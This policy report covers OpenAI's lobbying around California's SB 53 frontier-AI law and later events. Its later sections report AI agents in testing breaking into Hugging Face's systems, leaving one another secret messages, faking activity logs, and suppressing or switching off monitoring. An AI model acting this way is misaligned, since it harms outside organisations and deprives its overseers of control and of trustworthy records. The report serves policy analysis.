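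Successive versions of the bill on CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025) show two further changes. Developers would report incidents to the Office of Emergency Services instead of the Attorney General, and would no longer have to describe their testing procedures "in specific detail".

The committee wrote that the amendments responded to opponents' concerns but did not say which opponent had asked for which change. Of the changes on its list, only the higher revenue threshold matches a specific request in Lehane's letter. Three other industry groups (the California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet) objected to a threshold based on a company's size, arguing that small developers could also build dangerous models and giving the Chinese company DeepSeek as an example.

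### The clause on federal rules

The final bill included a form of deemed compliance. It allows the Office of Emergency Services to designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document as an alternative to the state's incident-reporting rules. The federal document must set reporting standards that are "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than" California's, and its purpose must be to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk. It does not have to require companies to report to California.

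A developer that wants to use this route must first tell the Office. The developer then counts as compliant only "to the extent that" it meets the federal standards, and failing to meet them violates SB 53. If the federal rules no longer satisfy the conditions, the Office must withdraw the designation.

The clause applies only to the law's section on incident reporting. Lawyers at Morrison Foerster (2025) also described it as an incident-reporting provision. *Governor Newsom's SB-53 Signing Message* (Newsom, 2025) calls it a "compliance pathway for critical incident-reporting requirements".

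OpenAI got a small part of what it had asked for. California allowed a federal rule to replace its own only for incident reporting, and only if the company complied with the federal rule. Neither of Lehane's proposed substitutes qualifies, because the EU Code is not a federal document and an agreement between CAISI and a company is not a law, regulation or guidance document. CAISI could in principle publish guidance on incident reporting, which California could then designate as a substitute.

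Other provisions reduce duplication without giving up enforcement. Developers must explain how they incorporate national and international standards into their frameworks, so they can reuse work they have done for the EU. When the Department of Technology recommends changes to the law's definitions, it must follow federal definitions as far as they suit the law's purposes. SB 53 also does not apply to the extent that it "strictly conflicts" with a contract between a developer and a federal body. If a company's CAISI agreement counts as a contract and bars it from disclosing something, this exception could excuse it from that disclosure, but its other duties would remain.

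Newsom went somewhat further in his signing message, writing that if the federal government adopted standards at least as protective as SB 53, California would need to act to spare companies duplicate or conflicting requirements. He urged legislators to align the law with any such standards while keeping its "high bar".

### Whether OpenAI opposed the bill

OpenAI is not among the supporters or opponents listed in the committee's register of 11 September. Anthropic supported the bill. The opponents included the Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group, while TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce opposed the bill unless it was amended. The committee cautioned that some groups might not have had time to update their positions after the latest changes.

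OpenAI tried to secure an exemption from state rules but did not formally ask legislators to reject SB 53. Industry Insider nevertheless counted it among the bill's "largest and most vocal opponents". That description goes further than the register does, but it is understandable, since Lehane's proposal would have removed most of the bill's force for companies like OpenAI. According to nomadsvagabonds, OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman was also among the backers of a political committee that had pledged more than $100 million to fight state AI regulation.

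The Assembly passed SB 53 by 45 votes to 7 on 12 September, according to the California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for the Senate. When Newsom signed it, OpenAI said it was pleased that California had created "a critical path toward harmonization with the federal government". This statement played up a narrow clause that has no effect until the state designates a federal rule. Fortune (2025) noted that the company had not endorsed the bill, and the United States Studies Centre, a research center in Sydney, described OpenAI's position as "soft support".

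### The subpoena to Encode

Encode, a small AI policy nonprofit, sponsored SB 53 with Economic Security California Action and the Secure AI Project. On 10 October 2025, Encode's general counsel, Nathan Calvin, publicly accused OpenAI of using intimidation to undermine the bill. Goldman (2025), in *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California’s AI safety law*, reported that a sheriff's deputy had delivered a subpoena from OpenAI to Calvin in August as he and his wife were sitting down to dinner. Encode also received a subpoena. Calvin said OpenAI had demanded all his private communications about SB 53.

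OpenAI issued the subpoenas as part of its litigation with Elon Musk, a co-founder who was challenging its restructuring. Encode had criticized the restructuring and filed a brief supporting some of Musk's arguments. Calvin believed OpenAI was using the lawsuit as a pretext to intimidate its critics and imply that Musk was behind them all. He denied that Musk funded Encode. He told Goldman he had waited to speak out until Newsom signed the bill because he wanted to keep the debate on the bill's merits.

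Another reason was a LinkedIn post in which Lehane wrote that OpenAI had "worked to improve" SB 53. Calvin said this was at odds with what he had seen, and argued that the proposal in Lehane's letter could have exempted OpenAI and other large developers from the bill's main safety and transparency requirements. Lehane's claim is defensible if he meant the clause on federal rules, which ended up closer to what OpenAI wanted. It does not fit the August letter, which contained no suggestions for improving the bill's safety duties.

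Jason Kwon, replying for OpenAI, said that Encode's support for Musk's case and its failure to fully disclose its funding raised "legitimate questions about what is going on". He wrote that the company wanted to know whether Encode was working with OpenAI's commercial competitors, and that subpoenas were a normal way to gather information in a lawsuit. He published an excerpt that he said contained all of OpenAI's requests for documents.

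Kwon's explanation accounts for the questions about Encode's money and its contacts with Musk, but less well for the demand for Calvin's communications about a state bill, which had little obvious connection to a dispute over OpenAI's nonprofit status. Receiving such a demand during the negotiations was a heavy burden for an organization with three full-time employees, though the timing does not prove that OpenAI meant to influence the bill. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, said that he and his group had also received subpoenas that in effect asked for a list of every journalist, congressional office and former employee they had talked to about the restructuring.

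Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, joined the criticism, writing in a personal capacity that "this doesn't seem great". He accepted that Musk was "out to get us" but thought there were many productive ways to engage with a bill like SB 53. Encode refused to hand over any documents, on the grounds that Musk did not fund it. Calvin said in October that OpenAI had not responded.

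## 2026: OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53

By the spring of 2026, OpenAI was lobbying for state laws on frontier models, as long as the states passed similar ones. In an interview that May for Politico's *Inside the next phase of OpenAI’s political strategy*, Chris Lehane said he wanted a "critical mass" of large states to copy one another until their laws amounted to a national standard. He called this reverse federalism.

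Congress was deadlocked, and Lehane thought California, New York and Illinois would regulate AI anyway, so only the kind of rules was undecided. He took the state-by-state approach from data privacy, where industry lobbyists had obtained nearly identical laws in many states while Congress passed nothing. Many privacy advocates considered those laws giveaways to the industry, partly because they did not let people sue. Lehane said OpenAI was asking for relatively strong rules on AI, which might also make the public less hostile to the technology.

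Politico reported that the California and New York laws largely reflected OpenAI's preferences, and Lehane said he had been especially successful with the two states' governors. Newsom's spokesperson, Tara Gallegos, denied that any one stakeholder had engineered the governor's decisions. Politico's description is only partly right for California, because legislators had not accepted Lehane's central request of 2025, that signing a federal or European commitment should count as compliance.

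Wiener, too, said in February that SB 53 would make a good national standard, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026). It was harder to say whether states could still go further once Congress had acted.

### The June blueprint and the July warning

On 2 June, OpenAI published *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a blueprint for a federal law. The Institute for Security and Technology, a policy research group, summarized the plan as writing SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 into federal law and then preempting state laws.

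In the blueprint, OpenAI asked for more than the voluntary partnership it had proposed to the White House in March 2025. CAISI would have to evaluate the most capable models before release, but it could not block a release, and developers could release their models if CAISI missed its deadline. Developers would also face liability for severe harms, with no blanket safe harbor, whereas in 2025 OpenAI had wanted liability protection for companies that joined the partnership.

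The Institute for Security and Technology worried that preemption could end the state laws before the federal system worked. Congress can preempt state laws in a single vote, but CAISI would need years to develop reliable tests, and most of the private assessors the plan depends on do not exist yet. Congress could avoid this gap by delaying preemption until the federal rules were in force.

On 15 July, in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, Lehane (2026) listed three things that state laws should share: a safety framework with published risk assessments, reports of serious incidents, and independent audits. The audits went beyond SB 53, since California's legislators had removed them from the bill the year before. But he warned that further provisions would produce a patchwork of state laws, and he told policymakers to guard against "mission creep". In his view,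 states should not manage significant national security risks or carry out highly technical reviews.

Kwon had made this argument about weapons risks in 2024, and OpenAI had repeated it in its 2025 letter. By 2026, the company still wanted federal law to displace state law eventually, but it no longer argued that California should leave regulation of frontier models to the federal government in the meantime, or that voluntary agreements should replace state rules.

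### Why the July incident fell outside the law

That same month, OpenAI models under test broke into the systems of Hugging Face. SB 53 did not require OpenAI to tell the state, because the law obliges developers to report only a "critical safety incident". The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection set out the four kinds of event that qualify:

1. Someone gains unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, or changes or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
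2. A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
3. A developer loses control of a frontier model, causing death or bodily injury.
4. A frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. Deception during an evaluation designed to elicit it does not count.

The first category does not fit, because the models broke into another company's systems and nobody was hurt. The second does not fit either, because no reported harm came close to the mass casualties or billion-dollar damage in SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk. Hugging Face said the intruders had accessed five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The third category describes the event well, except that it requires an injury.

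It is less clear whether the fourth category applies, since it does not require an injury. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reported that the law excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. But the exclusion covers only evaluations designed to make a model deceive its developer, and OpenAI was measuring how good its models were at hacking. The research nonprofit METR later found that the agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs, as Mission Local reported, which looks like deception of the developer. An official could still reasonably decide that it did not show a materially increased risk of mass death or billion-dollar damage.

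California officials decided that the law did not apply. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on 10 August, before METR published its findings, that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. His office later told Mission Local that SB 53 was never meant to require AI companies to report every cybersecurity incident.

OpenAI probably did not have to report the July incident because the 2025 amendments limited some categories of incident to actual harm. If loss of control alone had been enough, OpenAI would have had to report it. In *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, Winshell (2025) attributed the weakening of the bill to lobbying by the technology industry.

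Wiener told Mission Local that he believed SB 1047 would have covered the incident. He is probably right, because that bill did not require an injury. However, OpenAI could have disputed how much the hack raised the risk of critical harm.

Even a report to the state would not have informed the public, because SB 53 keeps incident reports confidential. The Office of Emergency Services will publish only anonymized summaries, starting in 2027. The public learned of the hack because Hugging Face and OpenAI chose to disclose it.

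### The request of 21 August

OpenAI's global affairs team asked for two changes to SB 53, according to *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (Constantin, 2026). Developers would have to monitor frontier models during training and evaluation for potentially serious incidents, meaning conduct that could bypass another organization's security controls and compromise its confidential information. They would also have to strengthen cybersecurity throughout development so that models could not get around their developers' internal controls. Constantin noted that OpenAI was the first major AI laboratory to call for changes to the law.

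Both requests would add to SB 53. The safety frameworks that the law requires already cover models used internally, but each company decides how much to monitor them. The law's cybersecurity provision is about keeping intruders away from model weights, not about preventing a model from breaking out, as one did in the July incident.

Lehane (2026) gave a fuller version of the proposal on 9 September in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*. He wrote that OpenAI had also advocated a California requirement that developers promptly notify affected parties in writing if a model under development or evaluation broke through another organization's security and materially accessed, altered or destroyed protected systems or confidential information.

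Such a rule would have applied to the July incident, but its value depends on the company's monitoring, because a company can only report an incident it has detected. KQED reported that Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI traced the attack to its own tests. The notice would also go to the victim, not the state. Lehane supported federal reporting requirements for other serious incidents and did not ask California to widen its definition of a critical safety incident. If legislators had adopted his proposal as he described it, OpenAI would not have had to report a similar incident to the Office of Emergency Services.

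The request is in some tension with the July warning about technical reviews, because the Attorney General would have to make a technical judgment about whether a company's monitoring was good enough before seeking a fine. However, OpenAI was not asking the state to test models, since developers would do the monitoring themselves.

OpenAI also made its request only ten days before the legislative session ended on 31 August. No amendment to SB 53 along these lines appears to have been published by early December. The new legislature convenes on 7 December without Wiener, so another legislator would have to carry any such bill.

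### The September endorsements

In the September post, Lehane called for mandatory national safety rules based on a model's capabilities. He wanted common testing, independent assessments, stronger cybersecurity and incident reporting, and he urged Congress to pass a law before it adjourned. Until then, he wrote, states should "fill the vacuum and raise the bar".

He also endorsed four California bills that had already passed the legislature:

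| Bill | What it would do | Position on 9 September |
|---|---|---|
| SB 813 | Set up a process for designating independent organizations to assess AI risks | Signed |
| AB 1405 | Create registration, independence and transparency rules for AI auditors | Signed |
| SB 1119 | Require age checks, risk assessments, audits and parental controls for companion chatbots that minors use | Awaiting Newsom's decision |
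| AB 1864 | Make gene-synthesis companies follow federal screening standards | Awaiting Newsom's decision |

Newsom signed the first two bills on the day of the post, according to Reuters' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026), or the day before, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*. OpenAI's endorsement can hardly have influenced either signature, but its support could still have mattered for the bills on chatbots and gene synthesis.

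None of the four changes SB 53. The two signed bills are the closest to SB 53's subject, because they help create the qualified, independent auditors that a future audit requirement would need. But as Lehane described them, neither requires a frontier developer to hire an auditor. He added that OpenAI would prefer the federal government to require technical assessments.

OpenAI admitted that it had not endorsed some of these bills and said it had reconsidered because of the recent jump in AI capabilities. Lehane instead listed SB 53 among the laws OpenAI "has supported". That description favors the company, which had sought an exemption in August 2025.

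### Backers and critics

After the July hack, Senator Scott Wiener told KQED that he still considered SB 53 strong but that the work was unfinished. In September he told Mission Local that people had dismissed his warnings as science fiction and that "we were right, and the critics were wrong". He and the sponsors of the New York and Illinois laws also asked AI companies to agree on a slower pace of development, with independent verification, until safety research caught up. *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact*, published by Wiener's office, presented the agreement as an addition to legislation. The agreement would go well beyond OpenAI's amendments to SB 53.

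Nathan Calvin of Encode, whom OpenAI had subpoenaed the year before, told Politico in May that the company had consistently worked to weaken both California bills and had helped water down New York's. But OpenAI's support for mandatory audits in Illinois surprised him, because he had expected it to push for a copy of the California law without them. He thought its position in Illinois looked like "a deliberate reset". He said this before the July incident, so embarrassment over the hack cannot explain the whole change.

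Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was unclear whether any company was complying with SB 53, Mission Local reported. Stricter duties would do little if the state could not tell whether developers were meeting the existing ones.

Other critics saw a commercial motive. Darren Kimura, chief executive of the AI control company AI Squared, said that extra staff and monitoring technology could create a "moat" around established companies if the rules eventually reached smaller ones (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). OpenAI said that its new safeguards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Kimura accepted that the protections might also be necessary. The Next Web similarly argued that well-resourced laboratories already did everything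 OpenAI proposed in September.

OpenAI answered that frontier safety rules should bind only "the handful of well-resourced laboratories developing the most capable systems". Lehane explicitly excluded startups, small developers and researchers working far from the frontier. This is consistent with the company's 2025 plea for small firms. Legislators could do this simply under SB 53 by placing the new duties only on large frontier developers, which would exempt companies below the law's revenue threshold. A growing rival would still face the full cost once it crossed that threshold, but it would no longer be a small startup by then.

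The suspicion about preemption is harder to answer, because OpenAI has said it wants a single national regime. The Next Web also pointed to Brockman's personal backing for Leading the Future, a political committee that campaigns against state AI rules. Politico reported that the group had spent more than $1 million opposing the congressional campaign of Alex Bores, the lead sponsor of New York's law. Brockman's donations are not company policy, but they give legislators a reason to ask how long OpenAI would keep supporting state laws if Congress offered a weaker federal one.

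### California's suit against OpenAI

California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI under general state law on 16 November over the Hugging Face incident. Xinhua reported that his complaint alleges violations of the Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and asks the court to end a public nuisance. Neither Xinhua's report nor *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) mentions a claim under SB 53. A breach of SB 53 could in principle support the allegation of unlawful practices, but the reported allegations concern inadequate safeguards and misleading promises about safety.

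Bonta alleges that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but publicly disclosed only 27. If so, SB 53's reporting rules revealed little about such events. Bonta is seeking $2,500 per violation from each defendant, far below SB 53's maximum of $1 million. He is also seeking any profits from the alleged violations and court orders to change OpenAI's practices.

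The complaint also cites OpenAI's disclosure in October that agents it was using internally could suppress monitoring alerts and switch off monitoring, according to Boone. This may come closer to SB 53's fourth category than the July hack did, because the agents were in internal use, not in a test designed to provoke deception. The state would still have to show that the agents had deceived OpenAI and that their conduct demonstrated a materially increased catastrophic risk.

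OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out for a problem every major AI lab had identified. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told Boone that the company would keep working with Bonta's office on safety standards "for the entire industry".
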